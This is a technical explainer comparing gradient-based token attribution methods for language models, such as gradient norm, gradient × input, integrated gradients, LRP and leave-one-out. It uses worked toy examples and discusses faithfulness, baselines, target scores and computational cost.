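# Gradient attribution for token importance in language models: how the methods compare and how to choose one

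## What token attribution measures

Token attribution is a way to explain a single output of a language model by scoring how much each input token (a word or a piece of a word) mattered to that output. The scores usually appear as a heat map over the text. Gradient attribution methods compute them from derivatives of the model's output, and these methods can contradict one another on the same sentence. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four heat maps of one film-review sentence, all for the same prediction by a version of the language model BERT that labels reviews as positive or negative. The token "eastwood" has the highest score in the sentence under gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient at a token. It has the lowest score under gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient with the token's own vector. It also has the lowest score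 under LIME, which uses no gradients and fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the text. Its score is somewhere in the middle under integrated gradients (IG), which averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one.

Suppose a developer suspects that the classifier has learned to associate certain names with good or bad reviews. The four maps neither confirm nor rule this out. They may disagree partly because gradient × input, LIME and IG give signed scores, while gradient norm gives only a magnitude. A token at the bottom of a signed ranking may have strongly lowered the score for the predicted label. But this explains the disagreement between some of the maps at most, since IG is also signed and still ranks the name in the middle.

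### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

A language model works on numbers, so a program first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps in a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A stack of layers updates the vector at each position, partly by adding in information from other positions. A final matrix then converts the vector at the last position into logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the program draws the next token from them. To produce a longer text, it appends the new token and repeats the process. A classifier such as the BERT model above also produces logits, but for labels instead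 of tokens.

Token attribution explains a single number, called the target score. This can be the logit or log-probability of the token the model produced, or the difference between that token's logit and a rival token's logit. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses this kind of contrast, subtracting a token's effect on the rival from its effect on the prediction. A token's importance can depend on which target score is used. For example, in a prompt about France, the word "city" may raise the logits of "Paris" and "Lyon" by the same amount. The word then helps explain why the model answered "Paris", but not why it answered "Paris" rather than "Lyon".

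The gradient of the target score with respect to an embedding is a vector with one entry for each coordinate of the embedding. Each entry is the rate at which the target score changes as that coordinate grows. With *f* for the target score, **x** for the embedding of one token and **δ** for a very small change to it,

*f*(**x** + **δ**) ≈ *f*(**x**) + ∇*f*(**x**) · **δ**

while all other embeddings stay as they are. If the first entry of the gradient is 2, then raising the first coordinate by 0.01 raises the target score by about 0.02. Ferrando and colleagues describe the gradient as the model's sensitivity to each part of the input, and treat gradient × input as a conversion of that sensitivity into an estimate of importance. The two can come apart completely. A token with embedding (3, −4) and gradient (4, 3) has a gradient norm of 5, but its gradient × input is 12 − 12 = 0.

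A writer can replace "apples" with "bananas" or delete it, but cannot shift its embedding by 0.01 in some direction, because no token has the resulting embedding. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) formally describe the embeddings of real tokens as a finite set inside a continuous space. To test how models respond to the space between tokens, they took points on the straight line between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas", none of which matches a known token, and inserted them into a question asking whether the fruit is red. Llama 3's answer moved smoothly between yes and no along the line. When asked for the fruit's most common colour, Llama 3 and several other models answered "green" for points in between.

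The gradient describes a real property of the model as a mathematical function, but it may not predict what happens when one word replaces another. The green fruit example is a reason for doubt, because the output halfway between two words was not a blend of the outputs for those words. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) raises a related concern that IG's path can run through points far from any real word, where the gradients describe the model's response to inputs unlike anything in its training. The gradient can also mislead when a classifier is already nearly certain of its label. A tiny change to any word's embedding may then barely affect the output, even if deleting that word would change the label.

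### Leave-one-out

The direct alternative is to take the token out and run the model again. Its leave-one-out score is the target score for the full text minus the target score for the text without that token:

score of token *i* = *f*(full text) − *f*(text without token *i*)

A positive score means that the token supported the output, and a negative score means that the model would have scored the output higher without it. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) set out the general method, erasing words and phrases as well as single vector dimensions and hidden units. *AttriBoT* (2024) applies the same subtraction to whole sources in a model's context, scoring each source by how much the log-probability of the model's response drops when that source is removed.

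An experimenter can remove a token by deleting it and closing the gap, putting a mask token in its place, or setting its embedding to zero, as *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* does. Each choice gives the model a different input, sometimes a very odd one, so the scores may differ. Leave-one-out directly measures the effect of a single removal, but that effect doesn't capture every sense of importance. If the answer depends on a fact that the prompt states twice, removing either statement may change nothing, so both score near zero.

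The main drawback of removing tokens is that it is slow. A text of *n* tokens needs *n* further runs of the model, and for long contexts, as *AttriBoT* notes, that can take orders of magnitude more compute than generating the response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses a limited number of removals to learn how well each part of the model's attention mechanism indicates influence, then computes the scores from the attention weights. Gradients take even less compute, since one forward and one backward pass give scores for all tokens at once.

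Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used gradient × input to approximate leave-one-out and reported that it selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive search. That is encouraging, but they were searching for the least important words in short questions and sentences, and their models predate today's large transformers. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, warn that fast heuristics, including gradient scores, can fail when pieces of the context interact or when a linear estimate understates the effect of a deletion. Their algorithm adds estimates of the higher-order terms that a gradient omits. They prove that, for models whose higher-order terms shrink fast enough, the number of model evaluations needed to estimate all leave-one-out scores depends on the acceptable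 error and not on the length of the prompt. However, those evaluations also involve derivatives, so they are not ordinary runs of the model, and the only language-model test so far is a small retrieval task on Llama-3.2-1B.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and utility

A heat map can be judged on its faithfulness, plausibility or utility, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing these criteria is dangerous. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the model's output. For token scores, this means how well they reflect what the output depends on. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to people. Utility is how much it helps with a stated task, such as deciding when to trust the model or finding a spurious cue it has learned.

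They illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the first kind of map convincing and the second silly, so they trust the model when it is right and do better at their task. The maps are useful, and plausible where the model is right, but by construction they are unrelated to how the model reached its output. The case is extreme, but any correlation between how sensible the maps look and how often the model is right would produce a milder version of it.

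Bastings and colleagues observe that plausible highlights may be enough to help people annotate text, but debugging requires faithful ones. As an example, they cite earlier research which found that BERT classifiers trained on IMDb film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a pattern such as "3 out of 10". A heat map that highlighted the adjectives instead of the numbers would look better to most readers but would hide this flaw.

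Nobody can therefore establish faithfulness by judging whether heat maps make sense. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also reject treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question, because any explanation simplifies and someone will always find an input on which it is wrong. Researchers can instead measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a certain kind of input, since a method may do well on film reviews and badly on question answering.

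### Who can compute a gradient

Computing a gradient requires a backward pass through the network, which requires the model's weights. Developers have the weights of their own models, and anyone can download those of an open-weight model, but outsiders who can only query a closed model cannot use gradient attribution. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) lists gradients among the things auditors get from white-box access but not from black-box access, and notes that recent audits of leading systems had mostly relied on black-box access.

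Leave-one-out requires less access to the model than gradient attribution. It needs only the target score for each altered text, which an outsider can obtain if the provider reports log-probabilities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) distinguishes this level of access from access to the weights. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses another method based on masking parts of the input to study reasoning errors in GPT-4o mini, a closed model. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2023) imitates gradient explanations through queries alone and reports results competitive with full-access methods, but it concentrates on images, which can be changed by small amounts in a way that words cannot.

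### What a ranking cannot show

A list with one score per token cannot show how two tokens interact. Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress", which a sentiment model scores as positive. Masking "never" turns the score negative, so a method that rates words one by one gives "never" a positive score. It also gives "fails" a positive score. Each score is defensible for that word in that sentence, but a heat map of them shows two positive words and not the double negative that made the sentence positive.

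Interactions between inputs can also make methods disagree even when none of them is wrong. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) work through the function *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂², whose second term depends on both inputs. If each input stands for a token whose embedding is a single number, with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3, the output is 10, of which 9 comes from the second term.

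| Method | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 10 | 6 |
| Gradient × input | 10 | 18 |
| IG, starting from zeros | 4 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, token set to zero | 10 | 9 |

Gradient norm and leave-one-out rank the first input higher, and the other two methods rank the second higher. Leave-one-out credits the full 9 to each input, since removing either one eliminates the joint term. IG splits the 9, giving 3 to the first input and 6 to the second. Nothing about the function makes one division the correct one, and a real model contains many such terms.

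Baniecki and colleagues show the same difficulty in a small transformer trained to add integers. They used AttnLRP, an attribution method that passes the target score backwards through a transformer under altered rules. It gave a minus sign and the number after it scores of opposite sign, although the two have to be read together. To address this, they measure how the presence of one token changes the score of another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise scores pairs and spans of tokens as well as single tokens. These methods are hard to scale because there are so many possible combinations. Kang and colleagues report that earlier interaction methods handled about 20 input features, and that theirs handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter.

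A ranking also applies only to the exact text it was computed on. Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question about which company had won a free advertisement, recomputing the leave-one-out scores each time. At one point, a single deletion changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. They object that a heat map suggests the model computes a weighted sum of words, which is accurate only for models that do.

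A heat map also doesn't show what rule the model follows. If "3", "out", "of" and "10" are highlighted in a review, the model may be responding to the number, to the whole phrase, or to those tokens in that order, and the highlights are the same in each case. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule, such as a certain kind of phrase at a certain position, from a dozen highlights. To tell such rules apart, the developer has to change the text, for example by moving the "3" or reversing the order of the tokens, and see whether the prediction changes.

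## How each gradient method computes a token score

Nearly all gradient attribution methods start from the gradient of the target score at each token. They differ in the inputs at which they compute it, in the rules of the backward pass, and in how they turn the resulting vector into a single score. A toy model with three tokens is enough to make them disagree. Each token has an embedding of two numbers, A = (2, 0), B = (1, 1) and C = (3, 0), and the target score is

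*f* = 3·min(A₁, 1) + 2·B₁ − 2·B₂ + 0.5·C₁

where A₁ is the first coordinate of A, B₂ is the second coordinate of B, and so on. For this text, *f* is 3 + 2 − 2 + 1.5 = 4.5. Token A adds 3, but the min function stops growing once A₁ reaches 1, so a small change to A has no effect. Researchers call this flattening saturation, and the nearly certain classifier mentioned earlier is a real case of it. B's two coordinates cancel each other out, and C adds a steady 0.5 for each unit of its first coordinate.

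### Methods that use a single gradient

The simplest methods run the model forwards once on the text and backwards once from the target score to the embeddings. This yields a gradient **g** for every token, with 2,048 entries in Llama-3.2-1B. There are three common ways to reduce those entries to one number:

L1 norm = Σⱼ |*g*ⱼ|

L2 norm = √(Σⱼ *g*ⱼ²)

mean = (1/*d*) Σⱼ *g*ⱼ

where *d* is the number of coordinates. In the toy model the gradients are (0, 0) for A, (2, −2) for B and (0.5, 0) for C. The L2 norms are 0, 2.83 and 0.5, and the L1 norms are 0, 4 and 0.5, so B leads under both. The means are 0, 0 and 0.25, so C leads, because B's positive and negative entries cancel. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work for each of the three reductions.

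In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove that the L2 norm gives, to a first approximation, the largest change in the target score that moving the embedding a small, fixed distance can cause. The L1 norm gives the largest change when each coordinate can move by up to a fixed amount, so it favours gradients spread over many coordinates. For example, the gradient (3, 0) scores higher than (2, 2) under L2 but lower under L1. The mean gives the effect of raising all coordinates together, a direction of no particular interest in an embedding space.

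Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the embedding **x** and adds up the products:

score = **g** · **x** = Σⱼ *g*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

The toy scores are 0 for A, 2 − 2 = 0 for B and 1.5 for C, so C scores highest. Each score is the rate at which *f* changes as the token's embedding is scaled up, but people usually read it as an estimate of how much *f* would fall if the embedding were set to zero. That estimate is correct if *f* is a straight line between the embedding and zero. This holds for B and C but not for A, whose score is 0 even though setting it to zero lowers *f* by 3.

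Even this name refers to more than one calculation. Liu and colleagues multiply the gradient and embedding coordinate by coordinate, as usual, but take the L2 norm of the products instead of their sum. B's products are 2 and −2, so its score becomes 2.83 instead of 0, and B replaces C as the highest-scoring token.

### Methods that average over several inputs

IG addresses saturation by computing gradients at a series of inputs between a baseline **b** and the real text. With *m* steps, the score of token *i* is

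score = (**x**ᵢ − **b**ᵢ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∇ᵢ*f*(**b** + (*k*/*m*)(**x** − **b**)), for *k* = 1, …, *m*

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to token *i*. All tokens move together, so at the second of five steps the whole text is 40 per cent of the way from the baseline. The program runs the model forwards and backwards at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the distance the token has travelled.

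With a baseline of zeros, A₁ moves from 0 to 2. Its gradient is 3 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the exact average is 1.5 and the score is 1.5 × 2 = 3. B gets 0 and C gets 1.5, so A has the highest score. The scores add up to 4.5, which is *f* for the text minus *f* for the baseline.

With five steps, A₁ takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Only the first two have a gradient of 3, so the average is 1.2 and A's score is 2.4. The total is then 3.9 instead of 4.5, which shows that five steps are too few. With 101 steps, A's score is 2.97. Individual token scores can still be wrong when the total is correct, because errors of opposite sign can cancel.

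SmoothGrad uses random noise instead of a path. It adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings, computes the gradient for each of *n* noisy copies, and averages the results:

averaged gradient = (1/*n*) Σₖ ∇ᵢ*f*(**x** + **noise**ₖ)

The user then reduces this vector to one number, for example with the L2 norm. In the toy model, noise with a standard deviation of 1 brings A₁ below the cap of 1 in about 16 per cent of copies, so A's averaged gradient is about 0.48, just under C's 0.5. With a standard deviation of 2, A's averaged gradient is about 0.93, and A ranks above C. The order of the two tokens therefore depends on the amount of noise, and nothing in the text or the model determines the right amount.

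Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that users have no criterion for tuning such settings when they don't already know which tokens matter. They left IG and SmoothGrad out of their comparison partly for this reason and partly because of the extra computation.

Gradient SHAP gets its name from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. A token's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when tokens join the input one at a time, taken over all possible orders. The number of orders makes the exact value impractical for a long text. Gradient SHAP replaces that calculation with random samples. It repeatedly draws a baseline from a set of baselines and a number α between 0 and 1, then averages

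(**x**ᵢ − **b**ᵢ) · ∇ᵢ*f*(**b** + α(**x** − **b**))

Some implementations also add noise to the text's embeddings. Without that noise, the method amounts to IG averaged over many baselines, with points sampled at random along each path instead of evenly spaced. Its scores match the Shapley values only under further assumptions, such as the model being close to linear between the baselines and the text.

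### Methods that change the backward pass

A backward pass multiplies local derivatives, one for each operation in the network. If one of them is zero, as for min(A₁, 1), nothing gets through to the token. DeepLIFT deals with this by running the model on the text and on a reference input. At each non-linear unit, it then replaces the derivative with

(output for the text − output for the reference) / (input for the text − input for the reference)

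With a reference of zeros, A₁ changes by 2 and min(A₁, 1) changes by 1, so the ratio is 1/2. A's score is 3 × 1/2 × 2 = 3, which matches exact IG without the intermediate steps. The ratio is simple for a unit with one input, but transformers also multiply varying quantities together, and an implementation needs either another rule or the ordinary derivative for those products.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target logit and shares it out among the inputs, layer by layer. In a linear layer, each input receives a share in proportion to what it added to the output. If input *i* has the value *z*ᵢ, output *j* has the value *z*ⱼ, and the weight between them is *w*ᵢⱼ, then

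*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ [*z*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / (*z*ⱼ + ε)] · *R*ⱼ

where *R* is the share, called relevance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For instance, if two inputs add 6 and −2 to an output of 4, and that output has a relevance of 4, they receive 6 and −2. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, derive this rule from a first-order approximation of the layer and the requirement that the total relevance stays the same.

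At an activation function, which takes one number and returns another, LRP passes the relevance on unchanged. The term 3·min(A₁, 1) adds 3 to the toy score, so A receives all 3. Arras and colleagues prove that an ordinary backward pass with different local derivatives gives the same result. For an activation function *h*, the program replaces the true derivative with *h*(*z*)/*z*. This ratio is 1/2 for min(A₁, 1) at A₁ = 2, so the gradient × input score for A is again 3. The program treats the ratio as a constant, which changes the gradients but not the model's outputs. This version also needs no ε, because the division by *z*ⱼ disappears from the calculation.

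Transformers need two more kinds of rule. One is for layer normalisation, which divides a vector by a measure of its size. Doubling the vector leaves the layer's output unchanged, so ordinary gradient × input scores at the layer's input add up to about zero. LRP avoids this by treating the divisor as a constant.

The other is for attention. At each position, an attention head compares a query vector with the key vectors of the positions it can read from. Softmax turns these comparisons into weights, and the head computes a weighted sum of the positions' value vectors. Each term in the sum is a weight times a value. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, their product is 2, and the methods share it out as follows.

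| Method | Weight (0.5) | Value (4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| LRP | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Gradient × input counts the product twice. LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends everything to the value. But a token can also matter by directing the model's attention to another token, and LRP misses that influence. AttnLRP gives half to the weight, by halving both local derivatives, and sends that half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. As Lee and Millan Arias write it, the rule for the softmax is

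*R*ᵢ(input) = *x*ᵢ · [*R*ᵢ(output) − *s*ᵢ Σⱼ *R*ⱼ(output)]

where *x*ᵢ is an input to the softmax and *s*ᵢ is the corresponding output. Arras and colleagues show that this is ordinary gradient × input for that operation. It doesn't preserve the total, which they justify by noting that a softmax has non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, as if it contained a constant term.

An equal split is a convention, since multiplying two numbers doesn't determine a correct way to divide credit between them. Arras and colleagues acknowledge a general trade-off between the methods. LRP and AttnLRP explain the logit itself, but only by treating parts of the model as linear. Gradient norm and gradient × input avoid that simplification, but they explain how the logit responds to small changes. ALTI-Logit, which Arras and colleagues compare with both groups, uses no gradients. It divides up the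 logit in two forward passes, also treating attention weights as constants, and doesn't trace the contributions of feed-forward blocks back to individual tokens.

Software can limit the choice of method. Lee and Millan Arias report that the original AttnLRP toolbox supports a few model families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen, BERT and GPT-2, and needs a modified copy of each model. They instead define rules for 47 basic tensor operations, so new architectures built from those operations need no architecture-specific code. Arras and colleagues' version, which uses altered derivatives, ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original toolbox on Llama-3.2-1B and BERT.

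### Combining gradients with attention

Attention weights are tempting as token scores because the model has already computed them, but a large weight on a position doesn't imply a large effect on the output. Hybrid methods use gradients to correct for this. A recent example is Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, designed for models that generate text one token at a time. In each layer, the score of position *i* is

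*H*ᵢ = max(0, λᵢ · Σ*w*𝑐*v*ᵢ𝑐)

where the sum runs over the coordinates *c* of the attention output, *w*𝑐 is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to that coordinate, *v*ᵢ𝑐 is the same coordinate of position *i*'s value vector, and λᵢ is an attention-like weight. The method adds up these scores over the chosen layers and normalises the totals. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for one generated token.

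Huang and Chan consider softmax weights too peaked, so they compute λᵢ by rescaling the raw query–key comparisons to run from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, instead of using the model's softmax weights. For comparisons of 1, 3 and 5, softmax would give about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, while the rescaled weights are 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle position gets far more weight than it had in the model, and the lowest gets none.

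Setting negative scores to zero also gives a token that strongly lowered the logit in every layer the same score as one that did nothing. Beyond the first layer, the vector at a position contains information from other tokens, so a high score for a position in a late layer may be due to an earlier token whose information had moved there.

### Explaining the whole output distribution

Liu and colleagues' Jacobian Scopes can attribute the model's whole output distribution instead of a single logit. They start from the final hidden state **y**, which the model's last matrix **W** converts into logits. For a direction **v** in the space of hidden states, the score of a token is

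score = L2 norm of the gradient of **v** · **y** with respect to the token's embedding

Computing the score takes one forward and one backward pass, and different choices of **v** produce different methods. If **v** is the row of **W** for a target token, **v** · **y** is that token's logit. Liu and colleagues call the resulting method the Semantic Scope, but it is the familiar L2 gradient norm.

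The Temperature Scope uses the direction of **y**, so **v** · **y** is the length of **y**. Making **y** longer multiplies all logits by the same factor, which sharpens the distribution without changing the order of the candidates. The method therefore scores a token by its influence on the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues show that this score ranks tokens in the same order as their effect on entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, as long as the logits keep their relative sizes. Changing a word usually alters those relative sizes too, and the Temperature Scope does not measure that part of the effect.

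The Fisher Scope is meant to capture any change in the distribution. The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its gradient at the original text is therefore zero for every token, so a first-order method would find nothing. Liu and colleagues use the second-order term, which depends on the Fisher information matrix

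**F** = **W**ᵀ(diag(**p**) − **pp**ᵀ)**W**

where **p** is the vector of output probabilities and diag(**p**) is a matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. **F** gives the sensitivity of the distribution to small movements of **y** in each direction, and the Fisher Scope sets **v** to the most sensitive one. Finding it takes some linear algebra but no further run of the model.

If the vocabulary had only two tokens, that direction would be the difference between their rows in **W**, and the Fisher Scope would rank the input tokens in the same order as the L2 norm of the gradient of the logit difference. With a full vocabulary, one direction is a rough summary. On Llama-3.2-1B, it accounted for about 37 per cent of the total sensitivity on average, and the top ten directions accounted for about 65 per cent. Each further direction requires another backward pass.

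This could help with translation. When Llama-3.2 3B translates Dante's "mondo", it gives "world" a high probability, so the logit of "world" is an obvious target. For a harder phrase in the same poem, the model spreads its probability over several wordings, so attributing one logit would explain an arbitrary choice among them. The same problem arises when a model continues a series of numbers. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, about 20 values are plausible under the model, so attributing the logit of "84" leaves out what made the others likely.

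The distribution-level scores have no sign, because an eigenvector such as the Fisher direction can point either way. A user who wants to know which words made a particular answer more likely needs another method.

### What each ranking answers

The toy model's scores show how far the choice of method can determine the result.

| Method | A | B | C | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
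| Gradient, L2 norm | 0 | 2.83 | 0.5 | Largest effect of a small change in any direction |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | Effect of stretching the embedding slightly |
| IG from zeros, exact | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | Share of the rise in *f* from the baseline to the text |
| IG from zeros, five steps | 2.4 | 0 | 1.5 | The same share, with an error for A |
| Leave-one-out, token set to zero | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | Effect of blanking that token alone |

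B has the largest gradient norm, yet blanking it doesn't change *f*. The gradient norm is still useful for finding which word to reword in order to change the output. For example, if another word has the embedding (1, 0), putting it in B's place raises *f* by 2, from 4.5 to 6.5. But someone who wants to know which words produced the score of 4.5 should look at A, because the gradient norm would mislead them.

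The case for gradient × input is weaker, because few people need to know what happens when an embedding gets slightly longer. In practice, they use it to approximate the effect of blanking a token, and in this example it misses the token with the largest effect.

To estimate the effect of a particular replacement, it is better to take the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the new embedding and the old one. For B this is (2, −2) · (0, −1) = 2, exactly the true change. One backward pass is enough to estimate the change for every word in the vocabulary. The estimates are exact here only because *f* is linear in B. In a language model they can be inaccurate, because replacing one real word with another is rarely a small step.

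Exact IG and leave-one-out give the same scores in the toy model because each token has a separate term in *f*. Their scores differ when tokens interact, as in the function *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂² above.

### Cost on a 1,000-token prompt

The following table gives the number of passes needed to score all tokens of a 1,000-token prompt for one target score.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
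| Gradient norm or mean, gradient × input | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, AttnLRP, Grad-ELLM, one Jacobian Scope | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 |
| IG with 20 steps | 20 | 20 |
| SmoothGrad or gradient SHAP with 20 samples | 20 | 20 |
| IG with 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leave-one-out | 1,001 | 0 |

If a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass, leave-one-out takes about 500 times as long as a single gradient and 25 times as long as IG with 20 steps. The backward pass may be quicker, though. On a translation example, Liu and colleagues measured 0.027 seconds for the backward pass and 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. Their backward pass was quicker because their code computes gradients only for the embeddings and not for the model's weights.

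But whether IG takes fewer passes than leave-one-out depends on the length of the text and the number of steps. Bastings and colleagues ran IG with 100 and with 1,000 steps. On a 1,000-token prompt, 1,000 steps would take about twice as many passes as leave-one-out. In the dataset with their shortest reviews, the average review has 20 tokens. Leave-one-out needs only 21 forward passes for a review of that length, fewer than IG with 20 steps. For short texts, there is little reason to approximate leave-one-out instead of running it.

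Long outputs also narrow the gap. If the user wants a separate heat map for each token of a 200-token answer, a single-gradient method needs 200 backward passes. Leave-one-out still needs only 1,001 forward passes, because each run over the prompt and the finished answer gives the log-probability of every answer token. In left-to-right models, each run can also reuse the stored results for everything before the removed token, which saves roughly half the work on the prompt. If one heat map for the whole answer is enough, the gradient method can use the answer's total log-probability as its target and needs only one backward pass.

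Memory may matter more than time on long prompts. A backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer, while leave-one-out can discard most of them as it goes and can run on several machines at once.

### The target score

Bastings and colleagues tested six configurations of the gradient method, two of gradient × input and eight of IG, so three names covered sixteen ways of scoring the same tokens. Their configurations differed partly in whether the target was a logit or a probability. For a language model, the gradients of the two are related by

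∇log *p*(*w*) = ∇*z*(*w*) − Σᵤ *p*(*u*)∇*z*(*u*)

∇*p*(*w*) = *p*(*w*) · ∇log *p*(*w*)

where *z*(*w*) is the logit of output token *w*, *p*(*w*) is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An input token that raises every logit by 5 has a large effect on *z*(*w*) but none on any probability. The log-probability removes this shared effect by comparing the logit with a weighted average of all logits.

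The gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by the factor *p*(*w*), which is the same for every input token. Gradient norm and gradient × input therefore rank the tokens identically under both. The same is true of the logit and the probability in Bastings and colleagues' classifiers, which turn a single logit into a probability. For IG, the factor changes along the path, so the rankings can differ.

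The target can also be contrastive, meaning the difference between two logits, as in the earlier "Paris" and "Lyon" example. Yin and Neubig proposed contrastive explanations for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022). Arras and colleagues use them to explain a model's choice between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

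The method still needs only one backward pass, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. For gradient × input, one can also compute the scores for "are" and "is" separately and subtract them. Subtracting separate scores doesn't work for gradient norms. If a token's gradients for the two logits are (2, 0) and (0, 2), both norms are 2 and their difference is 0, but the norm for the contrastive target is 2.83.

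The two outputs can also be whole responses. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses the log-probability of a preferred response minus that of an undesired one, such as a non-toxic answer and a toxic one. This suits questions about a model's general behaviour, but the scores depend on both responses, so a different toxic answer could change which prompt tokens score highest.

### Baseline and steps

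IG compares the text with a baseline, so changing the baseline changes what the scores explain. Bastings and colleagues list zero vectors, the average embedding, and the embeddings of special tokens for unknown or masked words as possible baselines. In the toy model, suppose a mask token with the embedding (1, 0) replaces all three tokens to form the baseline. Then *f* is 5.5 for the baseline, higher than for the real text.

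| Baseline | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Mask token (1, 0) | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Average of the two | 1.5 | −1 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

A drops from first place to 0 because A₁ is at or above its cap for the whole path. B goes from irrelevant to the strongest negative token. Both rows are exact. Gradient SHAP with these two baselines would approach the third row. It avoids choosing a single baseline, but its scores still depend on which baselines are in the set.

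A baseline of zeros clearly raises the earlier concern that IG's path can run far from any real text. Liu and colleagues examined IG's gradients along a path from zeros for a sentence in which the word "Columbia" should explain the prediction "liberal". Near the baseline, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few tokens. They link this to attention sinks, language models' tendency to attend heavily to the start of a text whatever it contains. Further along the path, words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The averaged scores obscured "Columbia", which the plain gradient norm had highlighted. One example with one kind of baseline doesn't rule out IG in general, but it shows why more steps may not help, since they give a more accurate average of gradients that may have little to do with the text.

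The number of steps varies widely between papers. Nguyen and colleagues use 5 steps for text, Liu and colleagues use 20, and Bastings and colleagues use 100 and 1,000. As the toy model shows, using too few steps can miss much of a token's effect when the gradient changes suddenly along the path.

### Sign and merging into words

Ranking signed scores from highest to lowest puts the tokens that most support the output first and those that most oppose it last, while ranking by absolute value puts both near the top. With the mask baseline above, C leads the first ranking and B leads the second. Nguyen and colleagues avoid the choice by keeping two lists, the three most positive tokens and the three most negative. Bastings and colleagues reverse some methods' rankings so that positive scores always indicate support for the prediction. Without this step, a comparison could make a good method look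 bad because its scores have the opposite sign.

Tokens are often pieces of words, so a reader who wants one score per word must combine the token scores, and the way they are combined can change the ranking. Suppose one word consists of three tokens that score 0.4 each, and another is a single token that scores 1. Adding the scores ranks the three-token word higher, at 1.2, while taking their average or maximum gives it 0.4 and ranks it lower. Sums favour words that the vocabulary splits into many pieces, and averages can understate the importance of a word in which only one piece matters. With signed scores, pieces of +2 and −2 add up to zero, so the word appears to have no effect.

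Arras and colleagues reduce gradients with the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm because summing either one over a word's pieces gives the value for the word's combined gradient. The plain L2 norm lacks this property. If two pieces have L2 norms of 3 and 4, the word's combined gradient has a norm of 5, not 7. Squaring the L2 norm doesn't change the ranking of single tokens, but it can change the ranking of words if the user adds up the scores of their pieces.

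## What formal results settle about these methods

A user faced with so many configurations might prefer to list the properties that any sensible score should have and keep only the methods that have them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) arrived at IG this way in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They had first considered experiments, such as altering the highest-scoring pixels of an image and measuring the drop in the model's output. But an altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. They could not think of an experiment that distinguished between the effects of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method.

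### The axioms behind IG

Their sensitivity axiom has two parts. First, if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature must have a non-zero score. Second, a feature that the model's output does not depend on must have a score of zero. The plain gradient and gradient × input fail the first part because of saturation. In the three-token example, both give token A a score of zero, although blanking it lowers the target score by 3.

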